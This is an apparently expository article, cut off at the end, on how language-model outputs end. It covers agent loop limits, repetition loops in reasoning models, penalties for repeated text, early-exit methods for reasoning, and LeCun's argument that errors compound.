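Google's interface lets developers adjust some of its filters. For categories such as harassment and dangerous content, they can choose how likely harm must be before the filter blocks a response, or turn the filter off. Google Cloud lists a finish reason for text that may violate copyright. The copyright filter also does not test accuracy, so it may stop an accurate quotation.

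### Limits on agents

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools. Each call runs the ordinary generation loop, and a second loop connects the calls. In Anthropic's software for building agents, the outer loop works like this:

```
repeat:
    response = generate(conversation)
    add response to conversation

    if response contains no tool call:       # <== AGENT'S STOPPING TEST
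        return response as the final result

    run the tools and add their results to conversation

    if the turn or cost limit is reached:
        end with an error
```

This loop continues as long as the model's latest response contains a tool call, although Anthropic describes it as repeating "until the task is complete". If the model writes that it has fixed a bug and calls no tool, the loop ends even if the bug remains. Developers can add tests that the agent must pass first, but those come from outside the loop.

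Anthropic gives the example of an agent told to fix failing tests in a file. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and finds three failures. In the second, it reads the relevant files. In the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and they pass. The fourth response contains only text reporting the fix, so the loop ends. With a limit of two turns, the agent would have stopped after reading the files, before editing the code. The developer would have received a turn-limit error instead of a final answer.

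Without a limit, the agent runs until the model stops calling tools. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but warns that a request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. It recommends a spending limit for agents in regular use. The agent can exceed this limit because the software can determine the cost of a response only after it arrives. Suppose the limit is $1.00, the agent has spent $0.95, and the next response costs $0.30. The software stops the agent after that response, when the total is $1.25. Other agents working under the main one can add to the excess before they stop.

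An agent can stop for a different reason than its last response did. Anthropic reports both reasons, so an agent that ran out of turns may still show `end_turn` or `tool_use` from its last call to the model. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, similarly reports one reason when a response reaches the provider's cap and another when the whole loop reaches a token limit.

Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers, which can repeat the cycle of generation and tool use within one request. Anthropic limits this to 10 iterations by default and then returns `pause_turn`. The developer's program can send the unfinished response back, which allows up to 10 more. Anthropic's sample code makes at most five requests, for a total of up to 50 iterations.

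Other providers treat excess tool calls differently. OpenAI lets developers cap the number of calls to its built-in tools, and the service ignores any further attempts. In July 2026, a developer reported on Google's forum that some complex requests combining web search with reading pages ended without a written answer, although the service marked them as successful. In some of the responses, the stated reason was too many tool calls.

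An agent's context window also fills up, because each response and tool result stays in the conversation. Anthropic's agent software then replaces older messages with a summary and continues instead of stopping. This lets the agent process much more text than the window can hold, though the summary may leave out instructions from early in the conversation.

### Which rules test correctness

The table separates endings that the model's own tokens trigger from limits that people or other software impose. Repetition detection and safety classifiers are in the second group because they check the model's output against criteria from outside the model.

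| Rule | What triggers it | Origin | Tests correctness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End token | The model produces it | Model's tokens | No |
| Stop token or stop string | The model writes it | Model's tokens | No |
| Tool call | The model asks for a tool | Model's tokens | No, though Google checks the form of the call |
| End of an agent's loop | A response without a tool call | Model's tokens | No |
| Output cap | Number of output tokens | Imposed | No |
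| Context-window limit | Length of prompt and output together | Imposed | No |
| Thinking budget (ends only the reasoning) | Number of reasoning tokens | Imposed | No |
| Repetition detection | Repeated or highly predictable tokens | Imposed | No |
| Time limit | Elapsed time | Imposed | No |
| User cancellation | The user's command | Imposed | Not by itself, though the user may have noticed an error |
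| Safety classifier | A suspected policy violation | Imposed | No, it tests policy |
| Limits on turns, iterations or cost | A count or a sum of money | Imposed | No |

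## Why generation gets stuck in repetition

An output cap or a repetition detector can end a response that keeps repeating itself, but the repetition comes from what the model learned and how the software chooses tokens.

### Repeated text and repeated reasoning

In a verbatim loop, a model writes the same tokens again and again. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes several such loops from a system that documents banking software. One task was to list the functions that a piece of code calls, naming each once. The model wrote the same function name on line after line until it reached the output limit.

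In another example, the model cycled through the same few rules about frozen accounts while the rule numbers kept rising, so an exact-match detector would miss the loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) uses a looser test that ignores list markers and capitalization and counts four identical lines in a row as a loop.

A model can also repeat the same reasoning in different words. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, under greedy decoding. In one, the model had to sort twelve letters into six two-letter words. It correctly counted the possible pairings, then kept restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. The wording varied at first, but eventually the model repeated nearly the same sentence endlessly.

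The other problem was to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model worked out that the four digits in the even positions must add up to 18. It then set one of those digits aside and required the other three to add up to 18 as well, which is possible only if the digit it set aside is zero. It wrote that this was a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake five more times. GPT-5's repeated attempts at a seahorse emoji followed a similar pattern.

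A model that keeps repeating the same reasoning can start repeating the same text word for word. In examples from two open models, *Circular Reasoning* (2026) shows the reasoning repeating well before the exact text does.

### Looping returned with reasoning models

In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to looping by showing that low-temperature sampling and beam search can produce bland, repetitive text. The same year, Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, which penalizes a model for giving repeated text a high probability. Looping later became less severe as models grew and developers improved the training examples for chat models.

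According to Pipis and colleagues, severe looping came back with reasoning models. These models learn from long worked solutions that often contain backtracking, restarts and restated facts, any of which can lead back to an earlier point.

To measure looping, Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with a cap of 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

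| Model | Responses that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The definition is strict to avoid counting harmless repetition. When the researchers counted any ten-token sequence that appeared ten times, QwQ-32B's looping rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were harmless, such as solutions that needed the same formula repeatedly. The strict rule probably misses some loops in which the model repeats its reasoning in different words.

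Within each family, larger models looped less. The OpenThinker3 developers trained their models on worked solutions from QwQ-32B, making them "students" of that model. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, but the 1.5B student looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

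Models also generally looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of responses to the 20 easiest. The two Phi-4 models were exceptions, looping more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

### When the correct step is hard to learn

Suppose at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. A student that learned these probabilities would take the correct step under greedy decoding.

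Now suppose the student can't tell which of five possible steps is correct. Each is correct equally often across the training examples, so each follows this kind of prefix with a frequency of 0.7/5, or 0.14. Training rewards matching these frequencies, as it did with the two possible continuations of "I am a boy". Restating a fact is equally easy in every example, so it keeps its full 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact. If this leaves the model at essentially the same point, with the same probabilities, it restates the fact again.

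Pipis and colleagues prove the general version. If the easy step has probability $p$ and the student can't distinguish the correct step from others in a group of $n$, the easy step wins under greedy decoding whenever

$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$, three indistinguishable options are enough. The proof assumes that the student can't tell the options apart at all, but partial confusion would also spread the probability and could have the same effect.

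To test the idea, the researchers trained a small transformer to walk from a start point to a fork and then along one of five branches to a goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the branch was the only hard step. Under greedy decoding, the model often bounced between the start and the fork, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. With shorter branches, the right choice was easier to learn, and the looping disappeared.

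The letter problem offers some evidence that this happens in real models. The researchers cut off OpenThinker3's response where its final loop began and had the student and the teacher each continue it five times under greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as a judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. This is only one problem, and the results don't show which steps the student had confused.

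### When a small bias persists

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks took one of the five branches at random and returned to the start after a wrong one. A model that learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly uneven, and it tended to favor the same branch each time it returned to the fork.

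Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. On average, the model visited its most frequent branch almost 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of tests. The top-ranked branch stayed the same between consecutive visits about 80% of the time, perhaps partly because the model had just taken it. But the second-ranked branch, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same about 60% of the time, so some of the bias must come from the learned probabilities.

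This resembles the divisibility problem, where the model made the same mistake after every restart. In the branch task, changing the training walks to slightly favor unvisited branches removed the loops under greedy decoding.

### Why a loop is hard to leave

Each repeated copy becomes part of the prefix, which makes another copy more likely. A little repetitive training data can be enough to cause this. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand training walks with an endless loop, the model's probability of jumping back to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant.

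Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured the effect in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated passages up to 200 times and multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in the next copy to get the chance of another full copy. After 200 copies, the typical chance of leaving the loop during the next copy under ordinary sampling ranged across models from about one in ten to one in 6,000.

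Top-p sampling can make it impossible for a model to leave a loop. If p is 0.9 and the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.92, sampling discards every other token, and that token's probability becomes 1. Once this is true of every token in the repeated passage, the model can only keep repeating it. In Chen and Wang's tests, half of the sentences reached this point after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model.

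Turning off top-p and top-k makes it possible again for the model to escape a loop, but the chance is often too small to matter. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, at a temperature of 0.6. With the model's recommended settings, 59 outputs looped until they reached the 3,000-token cap. Without top-p and top-k, 53 did.

### What a higher temperature changes

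All nine of the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped less at higher temperatures. The example with five indistinguishable steps shows why, if each step is treated as a single token:

| Temperature | Restates the fact | Takes the correct step | Takes one of the four wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
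| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |

At a temperature of 1, the model soon stops restating the fact, but is four times as likely to take a wrong step as the correct one. Changing the temperature can't change that ratio, because the correct step and the four wrong ones have equal scores. The model may still succeed if it can recognize a wrong step and try again, but it will need more attempts than a model that had learned the right probabilities.

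The results on the branch tasks fit this account. In a version where the correct branch was hard to learn and the training walks sometimes explored other branches, the model's walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model reached the goal in about 72% of tests. In the version with only a small bias, its walks were about as long as a perfect learner's, and it reached the goal in about 99% of tests. A higher temperature therefore compensates well for small learning errors but only partly for large ones. The OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, even though they had largely stopped looping.

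### Penalties for repeated text

Serving software can also lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount however often the token has appeared, while a frequency penalty subtracts an amount that grows with each appearance. The older repetition penalty divides a positive score by a constant and multiplies a negative one by it.

A fixed penalty may be too weak, because the probability of continuing a loop keeps rising. In ten of the eleven models, at least 77% of Chen and Wang's test passages stayed locked under a presence penalty of 1. A frequency penalty based on counts over the whole text eventually unlocked all the passages, but it also discouraged words the output needed. It reduced the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced in structured outputs from 66% to 43%.

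DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would extend a match with earlier text. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, evaluate this method, which several popular programs for running open models already include. With its usual settings, a match of $m$ tokens, where $m$ is at least 2, leads to a penalty of

$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,m-2}$$

For a match of three tokens, the penalty is 1.4, which divides the next token's odds by about 4 at a temperature of 1. For eight tokens it is about 23, which divides the odds by roughly ten billion.

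On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B scored 92.1% with no penalty and 92.0% with DRY. The repetition penalty lowered the score to 88.4%, and a rule that bans repeated sequences lowered it to 81.2%. But Chen and Wang found that DRY considerably lowered the scores of smaller models, especially on MATH-500, a harder test.

| Study | Model | Test | No penalty | DRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
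| Weidmann and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | GSM8K | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Chen and Wang | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Chen and Wang | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% |
| Chen and Wang | Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% |
| Chen and Wang | Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% |

Solving a math problem often requires repeating an expression exactly, which DRY discourages. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. The studies disagree partly because they differed in how far back DRY searched for matches. With the shorter range that Weidmann and colleagues used, Qwen3-4B regained 5 points on MATH-500 but was still 9 points below its score without DRY.

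DRY also misses some loops. To protect formatting, it doesn't match text across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, so a loop of short lines never builds up a long match. All 199 loops that Chen and Wang found with DRY switched on had at most seven tokens between such marks.

One proposed penalty depends on how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, and it triples with each further recurrence. Of 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 319 repeated themselves until they hit the length limit under the default settings, compared with 150 under the DRY repetition penalty and one under the new penalty. Scores on the mathematics tests stayed within about a point of the default. The new penalty still interfered when users wanted repetition. When asked to copy a text exactly, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 126 of 160 attempts by default, 76 with the new penalty and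 29 with DRY.

### Beam search and preference training

Wang and colleagues compared other remedies on their banking system, where loops could stretch a 28-minute job to 160 minutes. Under greedy decoding, 17 of 22 runs looped. Beam search with five candidates prevented loops in all 20 runs when it was set to stop once five candidates were complete, but 6 of 10 runs looped without that setting. The setting presumably matters because a looping candidate never reaches an end token, so it is never among the five that complete.

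Beam search needed 62.5 gigabytes of cache memory instead of 12.5 and took 18.6% longer than a greedy run without loops. Its success may not extend beyond tasks with well-defined outputs, because Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search can itself produce repetitive text. A presence penalty used fewer computing resources but fixed only one of the system's three kinds of loop.

The team also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. In each pair, the worse answer repeated a line 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The loop rate fell from 60% to 2% for function lists and from 45% to zero for diagrams. Training took 15 to 18 GPU-hours for each kind of loop. These rates are approximate because each test had only 25 to 30 cases, and 2% of that is less than one case.

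Unlike the other remedies, preference training changes the model's probabilities. But these pairs taught the model to avoid repeated lines, which may not help a reasoning model with a step it never learned. Pipis and colleagues suggest adding short hints to the training solutions at the points that are hardest for the student model, though they have not tested this. Some systems instead end the reasoning phase early when they detect a loop.

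### Evidence from larger models

Most of these measurements come from open models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, so they probably overstate how often the largest current models loop. The trend in the AIME results suggests this, and Chen and Wang also found loops in 15.6% of outputs from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 4.5% from a 35-billion-parameter one on the same prompts.

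Weidmann and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model. Without a penalty, 7.6% of its tokens extended a repeated passage of at least four tokens, and DRY roughly halved that share. But this measure also counts harmless repeated phrases, so it doesn't measure how often the model got stuck.

Pipis et al., Chen and Wang, and Weidmann et al. measured looping only in open models, and Weidmann et al. caution that their results may not carry over to closed commercial models. It is therefore uncertain how often the largest current models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI get stuck.

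The explanations may apply to other models better than the rates do. Any model trained to match frequencies will spread its probability across steps it can't tell apart, and Pipis and colleagues suspect that every model will loop on some problems that are hard enough for it. Larger models don't necessarily escape more easily once a loop has begun. In Chen and Wang's tests with top-p sampling, a loop that had reached three copies had an average 27% chance of lasting to the end of the test in Qwen3-1.7B and a 70% chance in Qwen3-8B. But in the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model was slightly more likely to escape.

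## Ending the reasoning phase of a reasoning model

A reasoning model ends its reasoning phase with an end-of-thinking token, writes the answer, and then produces the ordinary end token. The software appends the end-of-thinking token like any other and keeps running the network. The model then writes an answer because answers followed this token in training.

Training also teaches a reasoning model when to end its reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter open chat model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. An automatic grader judged 53.6% of these solutions correct. The team kept the wrong ones because it wanted to teach the process of reasoning. The trained model, s1-32B, therefore learned where to end its reasoning partly from solutions that ended at a wrong answer.

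### Overthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after the model can already answer correctly. To measure it, researchers interrupt the reasoning at successive points, insert the end-of-thinking token and have the model write a trial answer. They then discard the trial answer and let the reasoning resume.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-32B is asked for Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The correct answer is 109.

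| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, so about half of its reasoning came after it could answer correctly.

A single trial answer might be right by luck, so *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) sampled 128 answers after each line of reasoning and recorded the share that were correct. This share often settled early, sometimes within the first 10% to 20% of the token budget. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five open reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer, whether or not it was right.

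Researchers can identify this waste only afterward, using the correct answer or the rest of the reasoning, neither of which is available to software that has to decide during generation whether to stop.

### Budget forcing

The simplest control ignores the content of the reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues call it budget forcing, and it works in both directions:

```
# during the reasoning phase, before appending each token
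if the reasoning has reached its budget:
    token = end-of-thinking token
else if token is the end-of-thinking token and extensions remain:
    token = "Wait"
```

The first rule cuts the reasoning short, as vLLM's thinking budget does, and the second prolongs it. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a gentler version of the cut. When the model has used about 95% of its budget, the software raises the scores of the line break and the end-of-thinking token so that the model may finish by itself. The software forces these tokens only at the limit.

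In one example of the second rule, s1-32B had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the software appended "Wait", the model counted again and found three. The software would have appended "Wait" even if the first count had been right.

On the 2024 AIME, extensions raised s1-32B's accuracy from 50% to 57%, or two more of the contest's 30 problems. The improvement leveled off at six extensions, and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the end-of-thinking token too often can send the model into a loop. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a token trained to extend the reasoning. The trained token worked better than "Wait" where "Wait" already helped, but brought no significant gain elsewhere.

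### Settings for reasoning effort

Some models, such as Qwen3, let the user set a thinking budget in tokens. Commercial services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also offer effort levels, such as low or high, which change how long the model tends to reason without fixing the number of tokens. In OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the level is a line in the prompt, so it shifts the probabilities of the tokens the model generates, as any other instruction does.

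A user can also turn reasoning off. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that with Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the prompt then contains a reasoning phase that is already closed. This phase can be empty or hold a stock sentence saying that the thinking is finished.

Skipping the reasoning lowers accuracy slightly on easy questions and much more on hard ones. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 47.5% to 19.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

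### Signals for stopping early

A fixed budget sets the same limit on reasoning for every question. Early-exit methods instead check each reasoning trace for a sign that it has gone far enough, and insert the end-of-thinking token when they find one.

DEER uses the model's confidence in a trial answer. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the software waits for a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of direction, and then prompts for an answer. If the answer's tokens have probabilities $p_1$ to $p_l$, the confidence is their geometric mean:

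$$C = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_l)^{1/l}$$

A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 has a confidence of about 0.94. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the reasoning ends. Otherwise the software drops the trial answer and the model resumes reasoning.

Dynasor, described by Fu, Chen and colleagues in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024), ends a model's reasoning once enough of its recent trial answers match. To get a trial answer, the software appends a sentence beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer" and records what the model writes next. It does this at regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens, and doesn't count trial answers that contain words like "wait" or "hmm".

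EAT, short for "Entropy After Think", doesn't need a trial answer. After each line of reasoning, the software temporarily adds the end-of-thinking token and examines the probabilities for the single token that would follow. Their entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and large when many tokens share it. EAT keeps a running estimate of the entropy's variance and ends the reasoning when the entropy stops fluctuating. Each check takes about as much computation as generating one token. A small model can also do the checking for a large one. Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide when to stop Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose probabilities they couldn't see.

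Min and colleagues' method, PUMA, first tests whether the reasoning is still adding anything. A small separate model compares each step with the previous one and flags steps that mostly repeat it. At a flagged step, the software collects a trial answer, which must have confidence above 0.98. The trial answer at the next flagged step must be the same, with confidence no more than 0.03 lower.

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes DTSR, a method in which the model grades its own reasoning to decide when to stop. A check runs when the model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", if at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check. The model receives the question and the reasoning so far, and rates from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. Reasoning ends when the score reaches the threshold, which is set at 100. Because DTSR needs only a score,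 it also suits tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, where repeated trial answers would take a lot of computation.

### Tokens saved and accuracy lost

The developers of these methods report sizeable reductions in token use with little change in accuracy. On mathematics tests, Dynasor used 11% to 29% fewer tokens and EAT 12% to 22% fewer, both at the same accuracy. DTSR shortened the output of three Qwen3 models by 28.9% to 34.9% and changed their accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.4 percentage points. EAT's results on GPQA-Diamond cover only questions that the model eventually solved. On the other questions, the entropy often never settled, so the model used its whole token budget.

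Min and colleagues ran several methods on the same five mathematics and science tests and included the trial answers in their token counts. "Answer convergence", a simpler method related to Dynasor, stops the reasoning when consecutive trial answers agree.

| Method | Accuracy, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Tokens saved | Accuracy, Qwen3-30B | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | – | 81.7% | – |
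| Answer convergence | 35.1% | 81.9% | 23.2% | 90.9% |
| Dynasor | 45.9% | 36.6% | 79.7% | 3.0% |
| DEER | 57.9% | 21.5% | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% | 82.5% | 28.2% |

PUMA's apparent gain in accuracy on the 7B model comes entirely from two AIME contests of 30 problems each, so it may be due to chance. The trial answers can also use more tokens than they save. On a third model, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron, DEER used 30.7% more tokens than full reasoning.

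Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported less favorable results in an independent audit, *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*. They recorded the full reasoning of five open models on eight tests, then applied ten stopping methods to the recordings. On mathematics and science, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4% with full reasoning, 79.9% with PUMA, 77.3% with DEER, 70.9% with Dynasor and 70.4% with a variant of DTSR. Qwen3.5-4B's score fell further, from 80.2% to 68.6% with DEER, the best of those four methods for that model, and to 51.9% with Dynasor.

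No method performed best across all models and tasks. On tests of factual accuracy, Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5% with DEER, below the 52.4% it scored with no reasoning. The audit used slightly modified versions of some methods to fit its setup, which may explain part of the gap.

### Stable answers and correct answers

The question about Allen's age shows why agreement between trial answers is a risky signal to stop. Suppose the software checks at the seven points in the table. If it requires two matching answers, it stops at 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's age now. If it requires three, it stops at 1,024 tokens with the right answer but, counting the trial answers, saves fewer than ten tokens out of 1,065.

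Fu and colleagues acknowledge that trial answers settle whether or not they are correct. Agreement among them predicts that further reasoning won't change the answer, which is a good reason to stop and save tokens but not to trust the answer. Confidence is also an unreliable sign of correctness. Xiang and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially about wrong answers, and that longer reasoning makes this worse.

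Models sometimes reach a correct answer and then change to a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues calculated what share of the trial answers that came after a correct one were wrong. For gpt-oss-20b, the share was below 4% on three mathematics tests but 13% on GPQA-Diamond. The highest was 21%, for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a test of spotting made-up statements.

Some of these reversals come from the randomness of sampling. To distinguish sampling noise from real declines in accuracy, the researchers drew eight answers at each of many random stopping points and compared the results with a statistical model in which accuracy never falls as reasoning continues. The average drop from an earlier point to a later one was about 1.2 percentage points larger than sampling noise would produce. The effect is small, but the harm is easy to follow in individual cases. On one question, gpt-oss-20b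 first accepted options A and B, then raised a possible exception for trade secrets and dropped A. Its accuracy fell and didn't recover at any later point they tested.

A model can lose a correct answer by reasoning for too long as well as by stopping too soon. For most methods in the audit, stopping too soon was the more common failure. A rule that used hindsight to pick the shortest budget, out of twelve, that led to a correct answer would have raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on mathematics and science from 82.4% to 89.4%. Part of that gain is luck, since the rule gets up to twelve attempts at each question.

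### Limiting the risk of stopping too soon

Dong and colleagues don't try to find the perfect moment. They limit how often an early stop does damage. In their terms, a question is lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly and the shortened reasoning doesn't:

$$R = P(\text{full reasoning is right and the early answer is wrong})$$

A service operator picks a target risk, such as 5%, and collects questions with known answers. For each candidate rule, the procedure counts the lost questions and accepts the rule only if one with a true risk of 5% would be unlikely to lose so few. With 99 questions, a rule may lose at most one, because a rule with a 5% risk would do that well only about 4% of the time. The service then uses the accepted rule that requires the least computation.

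Candidate stopping rules include a fixed budget and a small classifier that combines the confidence and agreement of the trial answers with the length of the reasoning and how often words like "wait" appear. On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B and a 5% target, the classifier saved 50.6% of tokens and the fixed budget 33.6%. The classifier's accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 96.8% for full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, the fixed budget saved more, at 33.4% compared with 19.2% for the classifier. Over 15 combinations of model and test, the two saved similar shares of tokens, 22.7% for the classifier and 20.5% for the fixed budget.

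The fixed budget did well on MMLU-Pro largely because it also cut short questions that the model was going to get wrong, where stopping early couldn't reduce accuracy. The guarantee therefore limits the errors caused by stopping early, but not those that full reasoning would have made anyway.

It also holds only for questions like those in the calibration set. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a rule on one test and used it on another, the risk exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 pairs of tests. Recalibrating on the new test brought it back under the target.

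### When a forced ending doesn't end the reasoning

Early exit saves tokens only if the model moves on to its answer after the software inserts the end-of-thinking token. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether this happens in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, using four models, five mathematics and science tests, and two early-exit methods. They counted the responses in which the model later produced a second end-of-thinking token, as if it had still been reasoning. The table gives averages over the five tests.

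| Model | With DEER | With Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the two 14-billion-parameter models differ so much. Whether the software forced the reasoning to end matters more. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER on MATH-500, a second token never appeared when the model ended its reasoning itself. When the software ended it, the rate rose with the amount of reasoning removed, reaching about 40% when more than 90% was removed.

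The text before the second token reads like reasoning. In the affected MATH-500 responses, the model typically wrote 836 tokens before it and 405 after it. The word "Wait" typically appeared three times before the second token and not at all after it. The text before the second token also tended to be longer when the early exit had cut off more reasoning.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the model was giving the inserted token too little attention. A transformer's attention mechanism scores each earlier token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that determine how much each token influences the next prediction. While the model wrote its answer, the researchers added a constant to the inserted token's score throughout the network. Adding 4 multiplies that token's weight relative to any other token's by $e^4$, or about 55.

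For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER, this cut the rate of second tokens from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the length of the answers. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3% to 75.1%. Boosting the token that opens the reasoning phase, or the token ten places before the inserted one, had no clear benefit.

However, accuracy fell on the responses that had continued reasoning, from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 such responses in MATH-500 and from 84.1% to 68.2% on the 44 in GSM8K. Koh and colleagues conclude that the early exit had removed reasoning the model needed, and that the continuation inside the answer partly made up for it. In some of these cases, the model reached the right answer through this apparent failure to stop.

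Banning a second end-of-thinking token lengthened the average answer from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens and lowered accuracy to 69.4%. Adding a phrase that announces the answer just before the inserted token worked much better. It reduced the rate of second end-of-thinking tokens to 0.1%, with an accuracy of 74.6%. QwQ-32B was harder to change. It produced a second end-of-thinking token in 60.3% of responses even when the prompt skipped the reasoning phase, which suggests that it learned this behavior in training.

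Nguyen and colleagues found signs of the same behavior in newer models. After early exits, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained markers of continued reasoning, such as "wait" or "actually", while gpt-oss-20b's contained almost none. Matching words this way can misclassify some answers. The researchers also had another model judge whether the truncated reasoning supported the answer. Even among correct answers, the truncated reasoning scored lower than full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons, so a reader checking it may not find the step that justifies the answer.

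## Whether early errors spoil what follows

An early mistake stays in the prefix, so some researchers conclude that long outputs are bound to go wrong. Whether they are right depends on how the error rate changes as the text grows and how often a model recovers from a mistake.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun made the best-known version of this argument while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), his slides for a lecture at Harvard, he pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

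$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens the probability is about 0.004%. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

In an interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that his slide for a seminar in September 2025 stated this assumption explicitly. But the formula can survive without it. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ is wrong, given that everything before it is right. The probability of no error in $n$ tokens is

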